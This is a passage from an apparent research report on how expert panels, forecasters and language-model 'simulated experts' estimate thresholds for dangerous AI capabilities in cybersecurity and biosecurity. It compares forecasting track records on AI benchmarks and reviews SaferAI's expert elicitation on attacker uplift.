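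Kaddour and colleagues' models scored only 0.53 to 0.64 on SWE-bench Pro, but comparing this with Ge and colleagues' figures doesn't show that statistics beat judgment, because the two sets of figures measure different things. Ge and colleagues mixed strong and weak agents, so knowing which agents are strong already gives 0.66 on that benchmark, whereas Kaddour and colleagues looked at one model at a time, where the same knowledge gives only 0.5. Ge and colleagues also did not ask people to forecast the tasks. Nobody seems to have run a fair comparison, which would give specialists and a formula the same tasks, the same model and the same earlier results.

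### From a tested model to an imagined one

All of these statistical forecasts need results from the model in question, or at least from its parts. Ge and colleagues can predict very well how a new combination of language model and scaffold will perform (AUROC of about 0.93), but only if other agents have already used both the model and the scaffold. Their method can't make forecasts for a language model without any results, such as a borderline model.

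Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe models in a way that transfers more easily. They rate each item's demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for a very high one. They also rate each model's ability on the same scales. In their example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. On 15 language models, forecasts based on these demands beat methods that work directly from the text, especially on new kinds of task.

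Angoff judges could write such a profile for a borderline model and compare it with each task. They would then have to state which abilities make the model dangerous, and critics could challenge individual numbers in the profile. But the simple comparison predicts only success or failure, so adding up the predictions would bring back the rounding errors of the Yes/No method. To get better forecasts, Zhou and colleagues train a predictor on each model's real results. The evidence that the scales work also comes from models whose abilities the researchers had measured, not from invented profiles.

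Good estimates of difficulty don't correct an error in the borderline model's estimated ability. Suppose a suite has 40 tasks, eight each at difficulties of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. A borderline model with an ability of 1 would solve 20 of them on average. If the panel overestimates its ability by 0.79 units, the cut score becomes about 25, even if every difficulty is exactly right.

An error of 0.79 is typical. Ge and colleagues made the same average error for new combinations of known language models and scaffolds before testing them. With a real agent, evaluators can reach that accuracy from scratch by running about ten randomly chosen tasks, and improve on it by running more. They can't run any tasks on a borderline model, so any mistake about its ability stays in the cut score.

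## Forecasts of benchmark scores and dangerous capabilities

A judge who is wrong about single items can still get the total right, so how well people predict an AI model's score on a whole benchmark also matters. Since 2021, researchers have asked experts, trained forecasters and members of the public to predict how high the best model will score by a given date. Many of those dates have passed. The early forecasts were mostly too low, but the later ones have a more mixed record.

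### Early forecasts on mathematics and language

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best model then scored 6.9%. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but a model reached 50.3%, a score they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, they expected 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%. The other two forecasts were closer. The forecasters expected 73.0% on a video benchmark, where the result was 75.3%, and 70.4% on images altered to mislead the model, where the result was 66.6%.

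The MATH forecast of 12.7% was far too low only because the 50.3% result came out on 30 June, the date the forecasts were for. Until then the best score had been about 7%, so a forecast of 12.7% for the day before would have been too high.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs studies of forecasting, brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts, usually on politics and world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what later happened:

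| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

About one in eleven events forecast at 9.3% should happen, so one such event happening doesn't show that the forecast was a mistake. All four outcomes happening looks much worse, because the superforecasters' probabilities would give that a chance of about one in 32,000 if the outcomes were independent. But faster general progress in language models would raise all four scores at once, so this is closer to one big surprise than to four. If the outcomes depended on one another as strongly as possible, the chance of all four would be 2.3%.

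The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median domain expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 30 to 60. So general pessimism about technology does not explain their low AI forecasts.

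The Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of laboratory questions that Anthropic and SecureBio have used. It asked when an AI model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most expected this after 2030, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 model matched top-performing virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey.

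### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. Respondents made most of their forecasts around the beginning of that year. Around the same time, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used a formula to extend past trends to January 2026. The table shows the paper's forecasts for well-tuned scaffolds, except on RE-Bench, where it had results only for ordinary scaffolds.

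| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Survey median | Formula | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

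The survey medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The respondents and the formula made nearly the same errors elsewhere, overestimating scores on software repairs and underestimating them on hacking contests. The respondents also judged their own uncertainty well. Some gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the result, and 81% of these ranges did, averaged over the five benchmarks, though only 70% did on Cybench.

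The organisers recruited respondents through X and a newsletter about AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Such a group might forecast well in a year of fast progress simply because it always expects fast progress. But respondents who expected this milestone later forecast the benchmark scores slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

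Later forecasts have again tended to be too low. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of experts forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports median forecasts of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems.

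A commenter on that post pointed out that the set contained only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and a score of 14% would mean about two. A model with a 14% chance on each problem would solve at least five about 5% of the time, and the best of several such models would do so more often. The forecast for 2026 was too low under the question's rules, because the best score counts and can't fall. But a difference of three problems is weak evidence of how much the experts had underestimated AI.

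In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

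That result exceeded the public's median with more than seven months left. The experts' median could still turn out to be too high, but by at most 18 minutes. Individual forecasters also underestimated time horizons. One writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that their mid-January prediction for the 50% time horizon already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

### When a developer declares a danger level

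The 2025 survey also covered OpenAI's danger ratings, which at the time were low, medium, high and critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would do the same, and both rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also rose, from medium to high, though respondents had given that only a 30% chance.

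A model could reach the high level for those weapons either by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat or by giving meaningfully better help to anyone with basic training. Many respondents argued that truly novel threats would be hard for a model, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. These respondents also did not expect a model to help non-experts enough to reach the high level.

These forecasts were about a company's decision as well as a model's ability. A cautious company may raise a rating because it can't rule out the danger, and a company under commercial pressure may delay raising it. Epoch AI takes the higher rating as a sign that forecasters underestimated how much models help amateurs. The most direct measurement of that help, made with models from mid-2025, gave a different result.

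### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless type of virus. A random half could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models, some of them with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists forecast how many novices would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians:

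| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Five of the 76 people without language models succeeded, as did four of the 77 with them. These numbers are too small to rule out that the models helped a little, but a 27% success rate with the models is very unlikely, because about 21 people in that group would then have succeeded.

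These forecasters judged how often a certain kind of person would succeed at certain tasks with the help of existing models, so they did not have to guess how fast AI would improve. This is much closer to an Angoff judgment than forecasting next year's best score is, and their errors were in the opposite direction.

Part of the forecasters' error was underestimating how hard the tasks were, since they also expected too much of the novices who had no language models. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the report on the trial, says that the protocols proved considerably harder for novices than expert consultation and pilot testing had suggested. The virologists may have made the same mistake as Angoff judges who find an item easy because they know the answer.

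The researchers warn that the trial's result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, because newer specialised models make fewer errors in biological work and people may get better at obtaining help from them. Even so, they see a gap between models' scores on biology benchmarks and their usefulness to novices. The Institute's forecasters thus underestimated how well models would do on a written virology test and overestimated how much they would help at a laboratory bench.

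### Experts, trained forecasters and the public

On the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. In the laboratory trial, superforecasters were closer to the result. A tendency among superforecasters to give lower numbers could explain both results, because it would make them more accurate when little happens and less accurate when a lot does.

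Superforecasters don't always give lower forecasts of AI capability. In the survey of April and May 2026, the median superforecaster expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. The ranking in the laboratory trial is uncertain because the groups were small. When the researchers resampled their data, the three groups kept the same order in just over three quarters of the samples.

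On the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Educated members of the public did far worse and would have ranked near the bottom 3% of participants. But individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such rules.

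Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend. Taking a median also helps only when people err in different directions. In the laboratory trial, every group's median was too high in both conditions, so combining those medians could not have produced the right answer.

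An Angoff panel could therefore reasonably include both specialists and trained forecasters. But it has no trend to extrapolate, because nobody has a series of past scores for borderline dangerous models.

### A date or a level of ability

Almost all the benchmark forecasts were dated forecasts, which predict the best model's score by a certain date. An Angoff judge makes a conditional forecast, estimating how a model would score if it were only just dangerous, regardless of when or whether such a model arrives.

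Pimpale and colleagues' formula shows how the two are related, because it makes a dated forecast in two steps. It first predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date. Elo ratings come from chess, and here they summarise how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. The formula then predicts the benchmark score from the rating. With $t$ for the release date, $z$ for the rating and $y$ for the score, the steps are

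$$z = a + bt \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c+dz)}}$$

where the researchers fit $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ to past results. The equation on the left describes the pace of progress. The one on the right is a conditional forecast and contains no date.

In a test on 38 language models and six benchmarks, the formula was used to predict scores that had not been used to fit it. The typical error was 14.6 percentage points when the prediction was based on a model's release date and 8.0 points when it was based on the model's actual Elo rating. On these benchmarks, predictions from a known level of ability were therefore considerably more accurate than predictions from a date.

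That is only partly encouraging for Angoff panels. The researchers could fit the curve to models with measured Elo ratings, but a judge has to infer the level of ability from a verbal description of danger.

A forecaster with a good record on dates can still set poor cut scores, as an example with two imaginary forecasters shows. The example uses the same suite of 40 tasks, with difficulties spread evenly from −1 to 3. A borderline model, with an ability of 1, would solve 20 of them. Next year's best model will have an ability of 2 and solve about 27.

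- Ana knows exactly how hard the tasks are but expects slow progress, so she thinks next year's best model will have an ability of 0. She forecasts a score of 13, which is far too low. Asked about the borderline model, she correctly says 20.
- Ben expects an ability of 1 next year and thinks every task is one unit easier than it is. His two errors cancel, and he correctly forecasts 27. Asked about the borderline model, he also says 27.

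Anyone who chose judges by their forecasting record would pick Ben, but his cut score is seven marks too high. Next year's model is clearly dangerous, yet it would have only about an even chance of reaching that score.

### Which errors would affect a danger threshold

Removing the date from the question eliminates Ana's mistake, which was about the pace of progress, but not Ben's, which was about the tasks. The useful evidence for an Angoff panel is therefore the reason a forecast was wrong. Some respondents to the 2025 survey left comments that hint at the reasons.

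Some people who explained their Cybench forecasts thought developers would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. This mistake wouldn't affect a panel, because the developer tests its own model and has the score. Others expected the tasks to be hard for AI. Panel judges who made that mistake would set the cut score too low, so harmless models would count as dangerous.

Pessimists about OSWorld scores argued that the tasks required a model to understand images of the screen, which language models did poorly. Epoch AI notes that a model can do much of the work without a graphical interface. A panel could make the same mistake by assuming that a model must do a task the way a person does, which would also lower the cut score.

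FrontierMath shows the opposite error. Epoch AI's analyst thought a score of 75% by the end of 2025 was not unreasonable, because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. The best score was 40.7%. The analyst concluded that these levels do not cleanly separate what AI systems can solve from what they can't, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer by an informal argument. A judge who relied on such labels, or who shared the virologists' optimism about novices, could set the cut score too high.

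So the errors that would carry over to a panel could push its danger threshold either up or down. The evidence for them is a handful of explanations and one laboratory trial, which is far too little to justify adding or subtracting a fixed number of marks. The fact that experts have underestimated AI progress does not mean that an expert panel must set its threshold too low.

### Estimating the risk from the score

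Researchers have also collected forecasts conditional on test results. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate, given several hypothetical results. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full paper on the biosecurity survey, reports that the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if a model matched a top team on the virology test.

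In answering these questions, experts estimate a model's danger from its score, which is the reverse of what an Angoff judge does. A regulator could instead use these estimates to set a threshold, by choosing the highest acceptable risk and finding the score at which the experts' estimate reaches it.

Parry and colleagues' survey provides enough numbers to set a threshold this way. They asked forecasters to suppose that someone repeats the laboratory trial with newer models. The median forecast for the risk of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded. A regulator who wanted to keep the risk below 1% would set the threshold at about 38% success, halfway between 25% and 50%.

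That threshold would depend heavily on whom the regulator asked. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Their answers to the hypothetical questions moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. As with Angoff panels, this agreement doesn't show that their answers became more accurate.

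People who forecast the risk from a model that passes a test may imagine it as better at everything else than the model that eventually passes. The earlier experts predicted that the annual risk would rise to 1.5% if a model matched the top virologists, which o3 had done by April 2025. Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters no earlier than August 2025, and the median forecast was still 0.3%. The difference may have other causes, because the two surveys mostly used different kinds of forecasters, and some in the later survey may not have known about o3.

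Forecasts of this kind are hard to check. Nobody can observe a 0.3% annual risk directly, and a forecast about a just-dangerous model resolves only if people can agree on which model that is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends more conditional questions to help governments choose between policies, and also criticizes the field's lack of resolved forecasts to test its methods against.

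A developer could at least test the judges' skill using a measurable condition. Judges could estimate how a model that scores 70% on one public benchmark would do on each task of a new suite, and seal their estimates until a model first reaches 70%. The developer could then compare the estimates with that model's results. Because the judges wouldn't have to predict when a model would reach 70%, mistakes about timing wouldn't add to their errors.

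## Workshops in which experts imagined a model of stated ability

Nobody appears to have published an Angoff panel for an AI danger threshold. Existing proposals use experts in other ways. Gekker and colleagues, for example, sketch a threshold for network attacks that a model reaches if it writes malicious code that spreads between machines and very probably evades standard security products. Their experts would judge a real model's results without first estimating how a model exactly at that threshold would do on each task.

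The closest practice is a series of studies by SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. SaferAI's experts also imagined an AI model from a short description, but the description stated how well the model did on a test, and the experts estimated how much the model would help an attacker.

### SaferAI's pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a criminal group that attacks a large American company. The group gets into the company's network with deceptive emails, installs malware, then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts estimated the group's chance of success at one step, developing and installing the malware. They assumed that the emails had worked and that the group had full access to the AI model's abilities. Professional forecasters in another study had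 put the chance at 25% without an AI model, and the experts received this figure as a baseline.

SaferAI defined the imagined model's ability using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from hacking contests. Each task has a first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it. SaferAI chose five tasks with first solve times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each one, the experts assumed it was the hardest task the model could solve.

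First solve time ranks tasks by difficulty without relying on the judges, and the ranking has matched AI results fairly well. In Cybench's original tests of eight models without guidance, none solved a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes. In a later test by American and British government institutes, all five models solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks with times up to 32 minutes, but only a few with longer times. The experts noted, however, that a task can take people a long time because it is tedious or requires one obscure piece of knowledge.

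The workshop took place online and lasted two hours. SaferAI invited twenty experts, and nine attended. They worked in two groups, with people from the same organisation in different groups. Each task took 15 minutes. The experts spent half that time reading about the task and writing down a first estimate. They then discussed one another's estimates for five minutes and had two and a half minutes to revise their own.

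This resembles a two-round Angoff panel, although SaferAI wanted the discussion to clear up ambiguities and did not require agreement. Two experts left after the first hour. The other seven gave estimates for all five tasks, but SaferAI excluded two of these experts after learning in later conversations that they had misread the question. Their misreading shows that experts need more than a brief warm-up before answering it.

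### Two groups, two answers

SaferAI concluded that models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the attackers' chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve even the hardest Cybench tasks would raise it to 40–65%. The two groups differed sharply, which these ranges don't show. The table gives the average revised estimates, calculated from the individual answers that Murray and colleagues published. The first two rows include the experts who left early. The other three are based on three experts in Group A and two in Group B.

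| Hardest task the model can solve | First solve time | Group A | Group B | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The groups nearly agreed about a model that could solve only the easiest task, but differed by 34 points on one that could solve the hardest.

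Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves difficult problems would help them a great deal. It also thought the harder tasks were nearly as complex as real malware development. Group B answered that a contest task is an isolated puzzle, while real attackers must handle many interconnected problems at once. It added that few people know how to use a language model effectively for such work.

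The discussions probably widened the gap between the groups. On the fourth task, Group A's first estimates were 40%, 55% and 60%, and its revised estimates were 55%, 60% and 60%. Group B's two experts moved from 32% and 35% to 33% each. Estimates converged within each group, but the difference between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. On the next task, a member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a task was and more about whether it represented a real network.

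If SaferAI had run only one group, it would have seen close agreement on either 72% or 38% for the hardest task, with no sign that equally qualified people might give the other answer. A developer can't measure this panel effect with a single Angoff panel.

Later models have weakened part of Group B's argument. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated network attack in some runs, so AI models are no longer limited to isolated puzzles. But this doesn't settle the question put to the experts, who had only the contest task to judge by. A model that can solve Frog WAF might still be unable to complete a long attack.

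### What "can solve" means

Some of the disagreement came from the wording. The experts asked whether the model could solve the task once or consistently, and whether it needed several attempts. They also asked how well the company defended itself, how skilled the criminals were at using language models, and how much time they had. SaferAI noticed that the experts were answering under slightly different assumptions.

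In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) later defined a model's hardest task as one that it solves more than nine times out of ten. The model can also solve easier tasks, but it usually fails or makes mistakes on harder ones. The experts should infer what else such a model could do, and not consider only the skills used in that task.

The definition resolves the question about consistency, but few real AI models fit it. In the Rasch model, the chance of success falls gradually as tasks get harder, and going from 90% to 50% takes 2.2 units of difficulty. A suite with tasks in that range will contain some that the AI model neither reliably solves nor usually fails. Real AI models also solve some harder tasks while failing easier ones.

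SaferAI ran into this problem with BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. It ranked 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, mainly with a language model's help. The best system it knew of had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To find that system's "hardest task", SaferAI added up these ranks to get 113, then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the sum of the ranks stayed within 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them and three much harder ones.

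SaferAI calls the procedure imperfect. The experts' estimates describe a model with an orderly profile, but the developer has to apply them to a model without one. An Angoff panel avoids this particular problem because it gives each task its own probability, so its borderline model can have a better chance on task 29 than on task 4.

### Angoff's question in reverse

SaferAI's estimates reverse Angoff's question, because they are estimates of the danger given a test result, as the forecasts of epidemic risk are. The two questions sound similar but can have very different answers.

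Suppose 10 of 100 AI models are dangerous, and 9 of those 10 can solve a task. Half of the 90 harmless models can solve it too. An Angoff judge who pictures a dangerous model should put its chance of solving the task at 90%. But only 9 of the 54 models that solve the task are dangerous, so a model that solves it has about a 17% chance of being dangerous. A judge who confuses these two probabilities could be wrong by more than 70 percentage points.

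As with the epidemic forecasts, SaferAI's estimates give a threshold once a policymaker has set a limit. Write $f(t)$ for the attackers' estimated chance of success when the model's hardest task has a first solve time of $t$, and $L$ for the highest tolerable chance. The threshold is the shortest time at which the estimate reaches the limit:

$$t^* = \min\{t : f(t) \ge L\}$$

Suppose the limit is 40%. Group A's average reaches it at the second task, Network Tools, which took the fastest team 42 minutes. Group B's remaining experts are at 33% on the fourth task and 38% on the fifth, Frog WAF, so they never reach it. Fourteen of the 40 Cybench tasks have first solve times up to 32 minutes, and only four have longer times than Frog WAF. If a model solves tasks in order of difficulty, Group A would therefore set the threshold at 15 or more solved tasks, and Group B would set it above 36.

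The groups' thresholds are still far apart at a lower limit. At 35%, with straight lines drawn between the five points, Group A's threshold is about 25 minutes and Group B's is over four and a half hours. Group B's estimates also rise so slowly that small changes in the limit move its threshold a lot. Raising the limit from 30% to 33% moves it from the third task to the fourth, which is two hours longer.

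Group A's average also falls back to 39% on the third task. It should not fall, because a model whose hardest task is the third can by assumption also solve the second, and so should be at least as useful to an attacker. Two of the three Group A experts who completed the exercise lowered their estimates from the second task to the third. One explained that the third task was more tedious than creative, and that the previous model could be more useful. This expert was judging the task instead of the model. An Angoff judge makes a similar mistake by rating how hard an item looks without considering the borderline candidate.

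A limit for one step is also hard to choose in isolation. If nothing else changes, raising the chance of success at one step from 25% to 40% makes the whole attack 1.6 times as likely to succeed. A model that helped equally with three steps would make it about four times as likely. So a 40% chance of success at the malware step might be tolerable, but not if the model also writes convincing emails.

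The reversed method lets policymakers change the limit and read off a new threshold without calling the experts back, whereas an Angoff panel has to rate every task again if the description of the borderline model changes.

### Nine experts and a whole attack

In December 2025 Murray and colleagues published a much larger follow-up that covers whole attacks. Its nine scenarios range from amateur email fraud to espionage by a leading state. Human experts estimated the effect of AI on only one, in which a gang of about ten people holds a small or medium-sized company's data to ransom.

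SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The scenario has ten factors, including the number of gangs, the chance of success at each step and the damage per attack. With five benchmark tasks for each factor, a full set was 50 estimates per expert. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts worked alone, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, and then revised their estimates alone. SaferAI says such a process takes weeks or months.

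The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. As the benchmark tasks got harder, disagreement about quantities grew, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. The closer agreement on probabilities doesn't show that the experts understood them better, since a probability can't exceed 100% and an estimate of the number of attacks has no upper limit.

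Some experts were much better than others at recognising when they might be wrong. SaferAI checked whether each expert gave wider ranges on the questions where their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation ran from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering it. Another gave the same estimate for every task, as if the model's capability made no difference.

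Estimates also depended on the benchmark, rising more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task on BountyBench than on Cybench. This may be because the BountyBench tasks are more relevant to real attacks, or because the five that SaferAI chose cover a wider range of difficulty. A steeper curve is more useful for locating a threshold, because an error in the estimates moves the threshold less.

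SaferAI also tested whether an expert would notice false numbers. For the estimates without AI, it gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the reasons given for them. Murray and colleagues report that he objected to all three. The medical judges who received false performance data did much worse, but one specialist reviewing a dozen numbers in his own field has a far easier task than a panel rating a hundred exam questions.

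### Language models as simulated experts

Experts who know both AI and cybersecurity are scarce, so SaferAI used a language model for the other eight scenarios. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for this approach in general, on the grounds that a language model has learned from a vast technical literature and can produce thousands of estimates cheaply, and that other people can rerun the exercise to check it.

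SaferAI wrote descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists, such as a leader of simulated attacks on large companies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each of them. It compared their answers with those of the nine human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%.

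Those lower quantities greatly reduce the total, because the calculation multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack. If a simulated expert puts each of these 50% lower than a human does, the estimated harm is an eighth as large. The human experts did predict much larger increases in total risk than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large.

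Murray and colleagues call the simulated experts conservative, meaning that they expect AI to help attackers less. Lower estimates of harm make a danger threshold less cautious, because they reach the tolerable limit only at a higher level of capability, so more capable models would count as safe.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this may only be because giving one language model five descriptions doesn't produce five independent opinions. Like Group A, the simulated experts sometimes contradicted themselves by predicting less help from a model that could solve a harder task. Estimates that rise and fall in this way can cross a limit more than once, so the threshold would depend on which crossing the developer chose.

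In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied less harm with current AI than with none. They reasoned partly that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. SaferAI found that the way they expressed uncertainty also contributed. The estimates without AI allowed for rare, very large losses, which raise the average. The simulated experts gave narrower and more even ranges that left out those losses, which lowered the average even when their best guess had hardly changed.

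The close match on probabilities is encouraging, but it covers only nine people and one scenario. In the pilot, two groups of human experts gave such different answers to the same question that a simulated expert could have matched one group and been far from the other. Murray and colleagues report roughly this result from an earlier test, in which the simulated estimates were close to those of one of two human groups.

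### From capability to bioterrorism and computer worms

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has published two conversions of capability into risk, which Murray and colleagues summarise. In 2025 Luca Righetti wrote one on bioterrorism, and John Halstead and Righetti wrote one on computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Both conversions start from a hypothetical result on a benchmark or in an uplift study, a trial that compares people with and without AI help. For example, Righetti supposes that AI raises the share of science undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and estimates how much more likely this makes an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist.

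An invented example shows how such a conversion could set a threshold. Suppose that someone with this level of training attempts an attack once every 20 years, and that an attacker able to make the virus causes an epidemic one time in ten. If the share of people with this training who can make the virus rises by 10 percentage points, the annual risk of an epidemic rises by 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.05 percentage points. If a regulator will tolerate an increase in risk of only 0.02 points, the share can rise by at most 4 points.

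An uplift study measures what people can do with the model's help, so starting from one avoids the question that divided SaferAI's groups. But the developer then needs a trial with people to find out whether its model exceeds the threshold. A trial as large as the laboratory one with novices would take weeks and couldn't reliably detect a rise of 4 points. If the developer uses a benchmark score instead, someone has to estimate how much help the score implies, which is the question that divided the groups.

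### Asking about the outcome directly

One objection to SaferAI's approach is that experts should estimate the final harm directly, without splitting the attack into steps. The Forecasting Research Institute had biosecurity experts directly estimate the annual risk of an epidemic.

Murray and colleagues concede much of the objection. An expert may know roughly how often state hackers get into a certain kind of network without being able to list every way in, and a model built from steps will miss some of those ways. Experts may also picture different methods at each step, so that their combined estimates describe no possible attack.

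In the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post, a co-author defends the narrow questions. The co-author argues that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently, and that answers to a broad question would rely more on each expert's mental picture of the world. The experts might then imagine very different scenarios without anyone noticing.

Both worries can be justified. Experts may imagine different routes to the outcome in a broad question, or different ways of completing the step in a narrow one. SaferAI has a sensible rule against splitting a step when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how. Such data are scarce for harm from a model that doesn't exist yet, which favours narrow questions.

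Splitting the problem into steps improves the total only if the errors differ from step to step. Suppose two experts typically differ by a factor of 1.9 on each of ten steps, which is about the gap between SaferAI's groups on the hardest task. If which expert is higher varies randomly from step to step, the differences partly cancel, and the totals typically differ by a factor of about 8. If one expert is higher on all ten, the totals differ by a factor of about 600. The second case is a real danger because someone who thinks that contest tasks are weak evidence about real attacks will probably think so at every step.

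The factors themselves may also be linked. SaferAI treats them as independent, although gangs may attack more often once they learn that an attack pays well. If the number of attacks and the damage per attack each have an even chance of being 1 or 3 units, both average 2, and multiplying the averages gives 4. But if the two numbers are always high or low together, the expected harm is 5. According to the LessWrong reply, this is a limitation, but correcting it is probably not worthwhile because the experts would have to estimate even more numbers.

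## Whether experts can picture a model that is only just dangerous

SaferAI's experts at least knew which contest tasks their imagined model could solve. An Angoff panel on dangerous AI would know only that the model is just capable enough to enable some harm, and would have to infer what else it can do. There are good reasons to doubt that anyone can do this, though each has a partial answer.

### Nobody has met one

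A teacher on an exam panel can recall pupils who barely passed last year. AI specialists can't do the same, because there is no model they agree is only just dangerous. Each judge may picture a different system, and nobody can check which one is right.

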